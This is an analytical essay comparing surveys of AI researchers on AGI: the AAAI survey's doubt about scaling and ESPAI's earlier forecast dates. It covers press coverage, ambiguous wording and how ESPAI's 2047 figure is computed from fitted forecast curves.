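# Why surveys of AI researchers find doubt about scaling and earlier dates for AGI

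## Two survey findings that seem to conflict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual work. Survey teams have asked AI researchers about AGI since at least 2009, mostly about when they expect it and occasionally about whether they think current methods can produce it. Two of the results seem to conflict.

In one survey, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society based in the United States, conducted the survey among its own community for a report on the future of AI research published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025).

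The other comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023 among authors at leading AI venues. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that the year with a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round. That is a shift of thirteen years between surveys about fourteen months apart. (AI Impacts originally gave the 2022 figure as 2059. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put the one-year difference down to small changes in code and data cleaning.)

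### A few terms

Scaling means improving AI systems by using more computing power, more data and larger models while keeping the same basic methods. A pathway question is a survey question about whether a given method, such as scaling, will lead to AGI. A date question is about when AGI will arrive, or how probable it is by a given year. AAAI's 76% comes from a pathway question, and ESPAI's 2047 comes from a date question.

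A credence is a personal probability. Someone who thinks AGI by 2040 is as likely as not has a credence of 50% in it. ESPAI respondents gave their credences about dates as numbers, but the AAAI result is in words, which indicate credences only roughly. In an ESPAI question about whether AI systems in 2028 will be able to explain their decisions, Grace and colleagues defined "unlikely" as anything from 10% to 40%.

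2047 is the year when the average of many people's probability curves reaches 50%. Many write-ups call it the median forecast, which uses the word slightly loosely, because a median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order.

A sampling frame is the list of people from which a survey team draws its respondents. No ready-made list of AI researchers exists, so survey teams have to build their own. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 165,226 author names from AI papers on a preprint server, wrote to 99,516 of these people and received 4,260 usable responses. Other teams have built their lists from conference proceedings or from a society's own community, and each choice includes some researchers and excludes others.

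### The conflict as an argument

The tension between the two findings depends on a third claim that usually goes unstated. Written out, the premises are these:

1. Most AI researchers doubt that current methods will reach AGI.
2. The dates that AI researchers give for AGI are moving earlier.
3. Someone who doubts current methods should expect AGI late.

If most researchers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI, and those who doubt this should expect AGI to take a long time, then most researchers should expect it to take a long time. Yet their predicted dates have moved earlier. Either researchers are being inconsistent, or at least one of these premises needs to be stated more carefully.

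The evidence for widespread doubt is mainly the AAAI figure, with some support from an older survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of this NLP Metasurvey, which ran in early summer 2022 and asked respondents for their own answers and for predictions of their colleagues' answers. Only 17% thought scaling could solve almost every important problem in the field, according to The Decoder's *Where AI researchers agree and where they don't*, and Michael and colleagues found that respondents greatly overestimated the field's faith in scaling. The question was about language problems, though, so a researcher could disagree because of one stubborn problem in linguistics and have no view on AGI.

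ESPAI is the main evidence that researchers' dates are moving earlier, and nearly all of the movement came between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. The forecast for a closely related milestone, the automation of every occupation, moved later over the same period, from 2136 to 2164, then dropped to 2116 in 2023. The shift towards earlier dates is clearer outside the surveys of researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, finds earlier dates across expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power, with the markets and models now centred on the 2030s. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical AGI date was 50 years away as recently as 2020 and stood at 2033 in February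 2026, though 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that it had moved two years later over the preceding year.

No survey supports the remaining premise, that researchers who doubt scaling should expect AGI late. It is a natural inference, because if scaling isn't enough, someone has to find another approach, and that takes time, though how much is unclear. A researcher who thinks AGI needs only one more idea, and who sees thousands of well-funded people looking for it, might not add many years to their forecast.

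### How the press used each finding

Most readers have seen these results separately. In January 2024, VentureBeat covered ESPAI in *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The article opened by saying AI was moving at "an astronomical pace" and cited the forecast's shift from 2060 to 2047 as a sign of it. The headline put the milestone 20 years away, slightly sooner than the survey's 24. Further down, the article reported a much later date, 2116, for the automation of all occupations, and the researchers' warning that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting. It could not have compared these results with AAAI's, because AAAI had not yet done its survey.

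Journalists covering the AAAI report in 2025 could have cited the 2047 figure, which had been public for more than a year. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* both reported the 76% without a date from any survey of researchers. *Startups and academics clash*, by Barfield (2025) for the news agency AFP, included dates only from company leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI saw systems that point to AGI "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought the milestone could arrive as early as 2026. Barfield contrasted them with the 76%, which he presented as the view of "a majority of academics in the field". A reader would come away thinking that academics had only expressed doubts, when thousands of published researchers, many of them academics,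 had also given dates.

Press coverage also made the finding sound stronger. Landymore's headline was *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, and Gizmodo's was *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*. Both are stronger than the survey answer, "unlikely". Someone who gave scaling a 30% chance of producing AGI could honestly choose that answer, but few people would call an approach with those odds a dead end. Live Science and The Decoder also narrowed the subject to language models, although AAAI had asked about current AI approaches in general.

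Live Science described the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, which may also be wrong. People taking the AAAI survey chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% is probably a share of a smaller group.

Among academic writers, O'Donovan and colleagues favor the survey behind the 76% figure, which they describe as asking scientists to reflect on their own field. They fault ESPAI for treating its respondents as people with privileged access to the future, and argue that its approach hides the diversity and uncertainty among researchers. This criticism has some merit when a headline date is quoted alone, but less when applied to the published paper, where Grace and colleagues plot samples of individual forecasts and stress how widely they vary.

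### Early compared with what?

*Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the two findings as compatible. It cites the 76% figure and the dates 2047 and 2116 as reasons to doubt that AGI is near. The writer holds a strong view, putting the probability of AGI before 2033 well under 0.1%, but the post's reading of the survey is fair, because 2047 is early only compared with the dates in previous surveys.

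The researchers' date of 2047 is much later than the dates AI companies give. 80,000 Hours puts the company leaders' estimates at two to five years. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, mention leaders of frontier laboratories who expect AGI within one to four years, which is at least seventeen years before 2047. The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, who answered in October 2023 and might well give an earlier date today.

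The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a newer survey, found a similar gap. The Forecasting Research Institute uses it to repeatedly survey AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. By spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). That is three years later than ESPAI's 2047, but it does not show that researchers changed their minds, because LEAP used a different definition, surveyed different people and asked a conditional question.

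Part of the conflict comes from confusing "earlier" with "early". A researcher can consistently doubt scaling and expect AGI around mid-century, even after expecting it later still a few years ago. The thirteen-year shift is still puzzling, because it came after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT, which was built with the methods that AAAI's respondents later doubted. If researchers do not think those methods lead to AGI, it is odd that their success should have brought the expected date so much closer. The AAAI figure comes from a single survey with no earlier round, so nobody can check whether doubt rose or fell as the dates moved.

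### The four main surveys

| Survey | Fieldwork | Population | Respondents | Type of question | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP Metasurvey | May to June 2022 | Authors of at least two papers at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences, 2019–2022 | 480, apparently including 327 from a target population of 6,323 | Pathway, on language problems | Michael and colleagues |
| ESPAI | 5–24 October 2023; earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022 | Authors from the previous year at six leading AI venues (two venues in 2022) | 2,778 (738 in 2022) | Date | Grace and colleagues |
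| AAAI survey | Between summer 2024 and early 2025 | The AAAI community | 475, about 20% of them students | Pathway | AAAI |
| LEAP, Wave 8 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Panel of AI experts, superforecasters and the public | 264 experts and superforecasters completed both this wave and Wave 1 | Date | Forecasting Research Institute |

No team in the table asked the same respondents about both the pathway to AGI and its date and published the answers together. The supposed inconsistency is therefore between groups of people, and we can only infer whether any individual researcher holds both views.

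Several things could explain the mismatch, alone or together. The most obvious is that AAAI asked about scaling as a route to AGI, while ESPAI asked when AGI would arrive. ESPAI's 2047 date also combines the forecast curves of 1,714 people who disagreed widely, so it may not reflect what most of them believe. Definitions matter too, since ESPAI's date is 69 years later when the wording changes from every task to every occupation. The populations also differ, as AAAI drew on a society's community, two-thirds of it academic, and ESPAI on people who had recently published at competitive venues. Finally, the AAAI panel began its work in the summer of 2024, most of a year after the last ESPAI responses came in.

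## What researchers doubt when they doubt scaling

AAAI published very little about the question behind its 76% figure. It summarized the answers in one sentence of its report, writing that most respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. AAAI took this to suggest "doubts about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient for achieving general intelligence".

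That summary leaves out the rest of the answer scale, so readers can't tell whether respondents had a neutral option. It also doesn't show how many of the 76% chose the milder answer and how many chose the stronger one. If most chose the milder answer, respondents were much more open to scaling.

### How many people answered

AAAI does not appear to have published the number of people who answered this question either. It was probably below the survey's total of 475, since respondents chose their topics. The decimals in other chapters' percentages suggest how many people chose each topic. In the chapter on ethics and safety, three of the results are 58.75%, 49.38% and 71.88%, which match 94, 79 and 115 people out of 160. Nearly every other figure in that chapter fits the same total. Most of the figures on AI agents fit a total of 167. About 262 people answered on reasoning and about 147 on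 AI with a physical body. If the number who answered the AGI questions was within that range, the 76% represents somewhere between 110 and 200 people, compared with 361 if all 475 had answered.

A group of 160 is still large enough to show a majority, since a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. But respondents chose the topic themselves, and AAAI, in its chapter on AI with a physical body, warns about the bias this causes. Some may have chosen the AGI questions because they work towards AGI, others because they are tired of hearing about it. One result suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate. Van der Weij notes in a forum post, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, that 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

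### What the AAAI panel thought was missing

AAAI's summary gives no reasons for the doubt. The rest of the AGI chapter, which came from AAAI's panel of 24 researchers with contributions from Yoshua Bengio, Peter Norvig and Besmira Nushi, comes closest to explaining it. According to The Decoder, the researchers said that the AI systems of early 2025 struggled with long-term planning and were weak at causal reasoning and at interacting with the real world. They also said that the systems could not learn continually, meaning pick up new knowledge and skills after training, and had no structured episodic memory, the kind people use to store particular events.

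The last two gaps may be connected. AAAI's panel explains in its chapter on AI with a physical body that a system that only reads text or watches video typically learns which things occur together, while one that can act in the world can test what causes what. The panel considers a body sufficient for this but not strictly necessary.

All of these are abilities that models lack, and the list doesn't show how models could gain them. Larger models might plan better without any change of method, engineers might attach a memory to an existing model, and continual learning might need a new way of training. Two researchers could agree on which abilities are missing and still disagree about whether current approaches will supply them.

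Francesca Rossi, who led the study as AAAI's president, explained her own doubts to Brodsky in *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, where Rossi works. She pointed out that some models could solve gold-medal problems from the mathematics Olympiad and still fail at arithmetic that any elementary school student could do. She rejects scaling alone, but she would keep the neural networks behind language models and add structured reasoning. For example, a language model might propose an answer, and a second component that follows explicit rules would check whether it made logical sense. IBM has a research project along these lines, so Rossi is not a neutral judge of this approach.

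Many respondents seem to agree with her about explicit rules. Symbolic AI, the older branch of the field, works with formal rules and logical relationships between concepts. AAAI asked respondents what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% put it at 50% or more, and 24.8% put it at 75% or more. These figures don't quite establish the claim in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* that the vast majority of AAAI's members said neural networks alone would not be enough to match human intelligence. The question was only about reasoning, and the published results group together all answers of 25% or below, so they don't show how many respondents answered zero.

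Other respondents wanted better neural networks. When AAAI asked how to make AI systems more factual, 73% rated research on new neural network architectures as important or very important, a higher share than for any other approach on the list. The panel left open whether human-level reasoning will take breakthroughs beyond both language models and traditional symbolic methods.

### The older survey of language researchers

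The NLP Metasurvey is older and covers a narrower field, but its answers are easier to interpret because Michael and colleagues published the wording of every statement. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. They had no neutral option but could opt out, for instance by calling the question ill-posed. The percentages below combine "agree" and "weakly agree", exclude those who opted out, and cover only the 327 respondents in the survey's target population.

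| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Agreement that respondents predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 38% |
| Some important problems will require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts | 51% | 37% |
| Recent large-scale modelling is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
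| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling | 72% | 58% |
| Most recent research on model architectures is on the wrong track | 37% | 38% |

The gap between 17% and 47% was the largest in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion of scaling had misled researchers about what their peers believed.

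The full scaling statement allows for "resources (i.e., compute and data) that could come to exist this century", far more than anyone had in 2022. But with those resources, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would have to be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Because of the word "any", a researcher who expected scaling to solve nineteen out of twenty important problems would be among the 83% who disagreed.

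Many of that 83% didn't favour the older alternatives either. Only half of respondents thought explicit linguistic structure would be necessary. If the same people took a side on both statements, at least a third thought that existing techniques wouldn't be enough and that linguistic structure wasn't needed. Some of this group may have expected other expert-designed assumptions to help. Others presumably expected new methods that were not yet invented or were too recent to count as established.

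The 57% agreed that recent developments in large-scale modelling, "such as in language modeling and reinforcement learning", were "significant steps toward the development of AGI". Since 83% rejected the scaling statement, at least about 40% of respondents must have both rejected it and seen recent large-scale work as progress towards AGI. Michael and colleagues let everyone use their own definition of AGI, so these respondents may have had different goals in mind.

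The 72% figure is about priorities. A researcher could expect scaling to work and still think it gets too much of the field's attention. Michael and colleagues found that people who thought the field too focused on scale were also more likely to think private firms had too much influence (a correlation of 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match) and to worry about the carbon footprint of large models (0.38). Someone who objects to the emissions or to the firms' influence may be more willing to say that scaling won't work. Michael and colleagues suggest treating the answers as something between belief and signalling, since agreeing with a strongly worded statement can be a way of taking a side.

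The same caution probably applies to the 76%, because the argument over scaling was much more prominent by 2025. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* quotes Stuart Russell, a member of AAAI's panel, who thought the huge investments in scaling were misplaced because there had been no comparable effort to understand the systems. Russell is criticizing how companies spend their money, and his criticism would hold even if scaling worked.

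Michael and colleagues looked for opinions that tended to go together. The strongest pattern ran from enthusiasm for large-scale modelling to opposition to it, but this accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in people's answers, so researchers don't divide neatly into two camps.

### Four different claims

Headlines about the 76% tend to merge four claims:

- Scaling up language models alone will not produce AGI.
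- Scaling up all current approaches will not produce AGI.
- The current paradigm is a dead end.
- AGI is far off.

Anyone who doubts that scaling every current approach would be enough should also doubt that scaling language models would be, since language models are one of those approaches. The reverse doesn't hold, because a researcher might expect nothing from larger language models but a great deal from larger robot-learning systems. Live Science reported the 76% as a view about language models. That isn't what respondents were asked, but their answers support the claim, even if some of them took "current AI approaches" to mean little more than language models. The answers support the broader claim, about all current approaches, only if respondents read the phrase broadly, and nobody asked them how they read it.

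Calling the paradigm a dead end is a much stronger claim, because it suggests that work on today's methods contributes little or nothing to AGI and that researchers would have to start elsewhere. Sublime (2025), for example, comes close to this view in *The AI Race*, arguing that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI because of their many limitations, and that the dangers of AI lie instead in how people use and regulate existing models. But the 76% figure is only about whether scaling is sufficient. A respondent who thinks AGI needs a language model plus two more inventions could answer "very unlikely" and still regard language models as most of the way to AGI.

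Other evidence counts against reading doubt about scaling as a belief that current research is a dead end. Among NLP researchers, 57% saw recent large-scale work as a step towards AGI, and only 37% thought that most recent research on model architectures was on the wrong track. AAAI's panel saw "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied agents that match human performance, and thought the field might already have some or even most of the building blocks. Norvig, who contributed to the AGI chapter, had gone further in 2023. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents as a route to AGI, quotes an article from that year in which he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote that language models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI.

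The claim that AGI is far off entered the coverage when one news site retold another's story. The Ukrainian site Mezha picked up Gizmodo's "wrong path" story and wrote in the headline of its own article, *Researchers warn*, that AGI "is still a long way off". This turned a finding about methods into one about dates. AAAI's question didn't mention a date, and neither did the NLP Metasurvey's statements about AGI. The closest statement in the Metasurvey was that automation could plausibly bring changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century, and 73% agreed with it.

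| Claim | Evidence from AAAI | Evidence from Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling language models alone is not enough | Strong, however respondents read "current AI approaches" | Indirect, because the scaling statement was about NLP problems |
| Scaling all current approaches is not enough | Good, if respondents read the phrase broadly | Indirect, for the same reason |
| The current paradigm is a dead end | None from the 76%; the panel's remarks on embodied AI point the other way | Mostly against |
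| AGI is far off | None, because the question had no date | None, because no statement gave a date for AGI |

Most respondents to AAAI's question thought that scaling up current approaches, with nothing new added, would probably not be enough to reach AGI. This is narrower than saying that most AI researchers doubt current methods will reach AGI, and how strong a claim it is depends on what counts as new.

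### What counts as a current approach?

In the narrow sense, scaling means adding only model size, training data and computing power, so any change in how developers train a model goes beyond it. Researchers have measured the effects of this kind of scaling and summarised them in scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to these three quantities. As the quantities grow, the error falls steadily but ever more slowly, so each equal reduction requires a larger increase than the last. *Position* treats these diminishing returns as a bottleneck and as a reason to look beyond a single large model. The laws alone can't show whether scaling can lead to AGI, because nobody knows how low the error would have to go. They also describe a fixed training method, whereas developers keep changing how they train models.

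TechSpot paraphrased AAAI's question narrowly, as being about adding computing power and data to current AI models. AAAI's word, "approaches", is broader than "models" and may include several of the most important recent methods that "models" would leave out.

**Reinforcement learning on reasoning** gives a trained language model problems with checkable answers and rewards its correct attempts. The model learns to work through a problem at length before answering. Language models and reinforcement learning are both old, and Michael and colleagues had already named reinforcement learning as an example of large-scale modelling in 2022, so a respondent could fairly call this a current approach. Another could say it is more than scaling, because the developer has changed what the model learns from. AAAI's report supports both readings. Its chapter on reasoning mentions these models alongside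 combinations of neural and symbolic AI, as research that might bring some rigour to language models. In the AGI chapter, as The Decoder describes it, the panel found fundamental shortcomings in current architectures despite the advances in reasoning models, which suggests that it counted those models as part of the state of the art.

Language models can use calculators, databases and other software. In a project named Program-Aided Language, a model translates a task from ordinary language into Python code, the code solves the problem, and a model puts the result back into words. Scientific American classes this as neurosymbolic AI, a combination of neural networks and symbolic methods, because a programming language is a symbolic system. But AAAI's panel lists calculators and formal reasoning systems among the existing techniques for making language models more factual. A language model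 that runs code could therefore count as a current approach or as the hybrid that many doubters want. It might even satisfy the respondents who thought human-level reasoning needed at least 50% symbolic techniques, though that percentage would be hard to measure.

The same problem affects some of the field's most famous systems. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves Olympiad geometry problems, learned from artificial problems written in a symbolic language. Stockfish, the leading chess program, pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of possible moves. Supporters of hybrid AI count systems like these as successes. But in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", a standard text for believers in scaling, Richard Sutton argued that search and learning with large amounts of computing power have always beaten human-designed knowledge. Stockfish also uses search and learning, so it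 fits his argument too. Sutton told *Nature* that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake". Gary Marcus, one of the best-known advocates of hybrids, calls neurosymbolic AI a very large universe that researchers have barely explored, and a category that wide lets each side claim many of the same successes.

**Teams of agents.** An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and developers can have several of them divide up the work. Running more copies of the same model is a form of scaling, since it uses more computing power on the same method, but designing how the agents cooperate looks more like a new approach. *Position* treats it as one, presenting agentic systems as the alternative to "monolithic scaling", the enlargement of one model. A researcher who accepts this argument could tell AAAI that scaling is unlikely to produce AGI while expecting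 AGI to come from teams of language models.

The AAAI respondents who answered the questions on agents were split on whether systems of several language-model agents are essential for sustainable AI, with 51.5% saying they thought so. In their comments, many asked for a mix of technologies in which language models play a part but do not dominate.

The simplest way to give a language model a memory is to store text outside it. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and the model uses them in its answer. AAAI's panel describes this as one of the main current techniques for improving accuracy. Engineers can also use it to save notes from earlier conversations. Some researchers would say this provides much of the episodic memory that the panel found missing. Others would say the model has learned nothing, because continual learning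 means changing the model's internal settings and those have not changed. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether current approaches had closed the gap even though they agreed about how the system works.

Two researchers could both expect the first AGI to be a large language model, trained with reinforcement learning, that uses tools and has a lasting memory. One considers all of this current AI on a larger scale and answers "likely". The other thinks scaling only means making the model bigger, considers the rest new, and answers "very unlikely", so only the second is counted in the 76%. AAAI did not ask respondents how they interpreted the question, so nobody knows how much of the 76% reflects their use of words rather than their technical expectations. Wording probably doesn't explain all of it, because many respondents wanted new architectures or more symbolic AI.

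### How the phrase changes over time

The word "current" also means something different each year. For the NLP researchers who answered in 2022, the leading examples of scaling were GPT-3 and PaLM, large models that had learned mainly by predicting text. A year later, Michael and colleagues wondered how opinions had changed. They wrote that training on more data had brought further gains, but that the best models also used new techniques such as Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by judging answers against written principles. Most people would have called success with such a model a victory for scaling, but it would not have shown that the 17% were literally right, because Constitutional AI was not an established technique when they answered.

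This makes doubt about scaling hard to test against events. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, complained after the release of GPT-3 in 2020 that AI researchers had no coherent model of how progress happens and learned nothing from their failed predictions. The complaint is too sweeping, and in the same essay Gwern thought GPT-3 unlikely to set off an arms race. But the prediction that scaling alone won't be enough is compatible with many outcomes. If AGI comes from language models with a few important additions, both the doubters and the believers could claim to have been right.

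If AAAI asked its question again in the same words and the share of researchers expressing doubt fell from 76% to 50%, the reason would be unclear. Researchers might have become more confident in the methods of early 2025, or their confidence in those methods might be unchanged but they now count agents and long-term memory as current approaches. To tell which explanation is right, a survey team would have to name the methods. For example, it could ask whether AGI could come from a much larger language model with the same training methods and no outside tools, and then ask again with each addition allowed.

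## How a date such as 2047 is produced

AAAI got its 76% by counting answers. Grace and colleagues got ESPAI's 2047 by averaging 1,714 forecast curves and finding the year when the average reaches 50%, so the result need not be a year that any respondent gave.

### Three answers from each person

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used two versions of the HLMI question. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half gave the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years framing). Everyone had to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major disruption, so the forecast doesn't account for a war or other disaster that stops research.

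In both versions, a respondent ends up with three pairs of a year and a probability, or three points on a graph.

Grace and colleagues removed answers that were incomplete or made no sense, roughly 8% of the total across all the survey's questions about milestones. A few people gave lower probabilities for later dates, which is impossible because anything that happens within 10 years has also happened within 20. Others seem to have split 100% among the three dates. Where someone had typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, the team converted it.

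### Fitting a curve to the answers

Three points don't show what a person thinks about every other year, and respondents in the two groups answered about different things. To combine them, Grace and colleagues needed a full curve for each person, giving the probability that HLMI has arrived by any given year. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times. The probability that the event has happened within t years is

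F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) · θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ · e^(−x/θ) dx

Two numbers determine the curve. The scale, θ, stretches it over more or fewer years, and the shape, k, controls how it rises. When k is large, the probability stays near zero for a while and then climbs steeply. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1.

Fitting means finding the k and θ that bring the curve as close as possible to the person's three points. If the respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for t₁, t₂ and t₃ years, the best curve is the one with the smallest total squared error:

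E = (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

For example, a respondent might expect a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, reports these as the median answers to the three fixed-probabilities questions. The best fit to these answers has a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years.

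| Years from 2023 | Calendar year | Respondent's answer | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2028 | 10% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 2043 | 50% | 50.3% |
| 50 | 2073 | 90% | 89.5% |

The curve gives a probability for years the respondent never mentioned. For 2047 it is about 59%, which would be averaged with the other respondents' probabilities for that year.

The fit is not always this close. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases the gamma curve matched two of a respondent's points and ignored the third. One person had put the chance at 90% after 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which turns a real doubt into near certainty. The missed point was always the 10% or the 90% one, never the 50% one. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three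 points, the average hardly changed. (The flexible curves come from his own commercial software, but he has published the fitted results.)

### What happened to "never"

Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" where the survey asked for a number of years. Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100,000,000 years. In the 2022 round, they had used the highest number that any other respondent gave. They report that the exact size of the substituted number did not affect the results.

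Very few people seem to have answered this way for HLMI. In Adamczewski's tables, the mean answer to the 90% question is 457,000 years, which is what four answers of 100,000,000 years among 875 people would produce. The mean answer to the 50% question is 1,310 years, which is too low for even one person to have given that answer.

The curve fitting also loses most of the information in a "never" answer. Every gamma curve climbs towards 100%, so none can represent a person who sees a 20% chance that HLMI will never arrive. Suppose someone answers 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. The curve with the smallest squared error passes through the first two points and reaches 90% after a little over 50 years, so it is almost identical to the curve for someone who answered 5, 20 and 50. This distorts the late part of the forecast much more than the year at which it crosses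 50%.

### Averaging the curves

For each year, Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities:

A(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F₁₇₁₄(t)) / 1714

The headline year, 2047, is when A(t) reaches 50%. The curve reaches 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, so it takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50% and another 63 to reach 80%.

Averaging probabilities instead of years limits the influence of extreme answers. Because a probability must be between 0 and 1, one respondent can move the average by no more than about 0.06 percentage points. If Grace and colleagues had averaged the years people gave for a 50% chance, a few very large answers would have put the average date for HLMI more than a thousand years away.

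The disadvantage of averaging probabilities is that a sceptic's degree of confidence barely affects the result. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% have a mean of 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% only lowers the mean to 5.05%. Some forecasting researchers prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. Adamczewski couldn't apply this to ESPAI because many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single such value dominates the result.

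An average curve also combines each forecaster's own uncertainty with disagreement between forecasters. If one forecaster is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain that it will arrive in 2090, the average of their curves stays at 50% for the sixty years in between, even though neither of them is uncertain. ESPAI's curve is smoother, but part of its long slope also comes from disagreement between forecasters.

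### The same question asked two ways

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned 875 respondents to the fixed-probabilities framing and 837 to the fixed-years framing, so any large difference between the groups should come from the framing. The average curve for the fixed-probabilities group crossed 50% after 17 years, in 2040. The average curve for the fixed-years group crossed it after 34 years, in 2057.

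The difference already appears in the answers before any curve is fitted to them. The table gives the median answer from Adamczewski's reanalysis and the range that contains the middle 70% of answers.

| What respondents had to estimate | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance of HLMI | 5 | 2 to 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 7 to 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 15 to 100 |
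| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |

The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years when asked for a date, but a 30% chance when asked how likely it was within 20 years. Both answers should express the same belief, so a group with settled views would have given matching ones.

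The effect extends beyond HLMI. Grace and colleagues found later predictions under the fixed-years framing in all three rounds of the survey. For the automation of retail sales work, the median view under fixed years was a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of the answers under fixed probabilities gave an earlier date for that 50% chance, by Adamczewski's count.

Nobody has established why this happens. Respondents may treat the numbers in a question as hints. Someone who reads "40 years" may assume that forty years is a sensible horizon. If respondents must name a date for a 10% chance, they have to start with an early one, and may then place the 50% date soon after it. Hints would have more influence on people who had no ready answer, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive.

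Grace and colleagues say in their preprint that no one knows which framing is more accurate, and they gave the two equal weight. That is reasonable without grounds for preferring either, but it makes 2047 a compromise that neither group would have produced alone. Judging by its mean answers for 20 and 40 years, the fixed-years group gave HLMI roughly a 40% chance by 2047, so the fixed-probabilities group must have given it roughly 60%.

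### How precise is the year?

The narrow band around the average curve in Grace and colleagues' chart is a 95% confidence interval for the average. It shows how much the curve might shift with a different sample of the same size, and it is narrow because the sample was large. It does not measure how closely researchers agree. Adamczewski shows that a band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

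Sampling error is therefore a small part of the uncertainty. A sample ten times as large would narrow the band further but leave the seventeen-year gap between the framings. A survey that had used only one framing could have reported 2040 or 2057 with the same respondents and mathematics. The wording of the milestone matters even more, since ESPAI's date for automating every occupation is decades later.

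The same survey also gives an indirect estimate. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If each area kept progressing at the same speed, the median time to human level would be 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years in the direct forecast. They call this estimate very rough. It leaves out the acceleration that most respondents had noticed, and nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before AI as a whole did.

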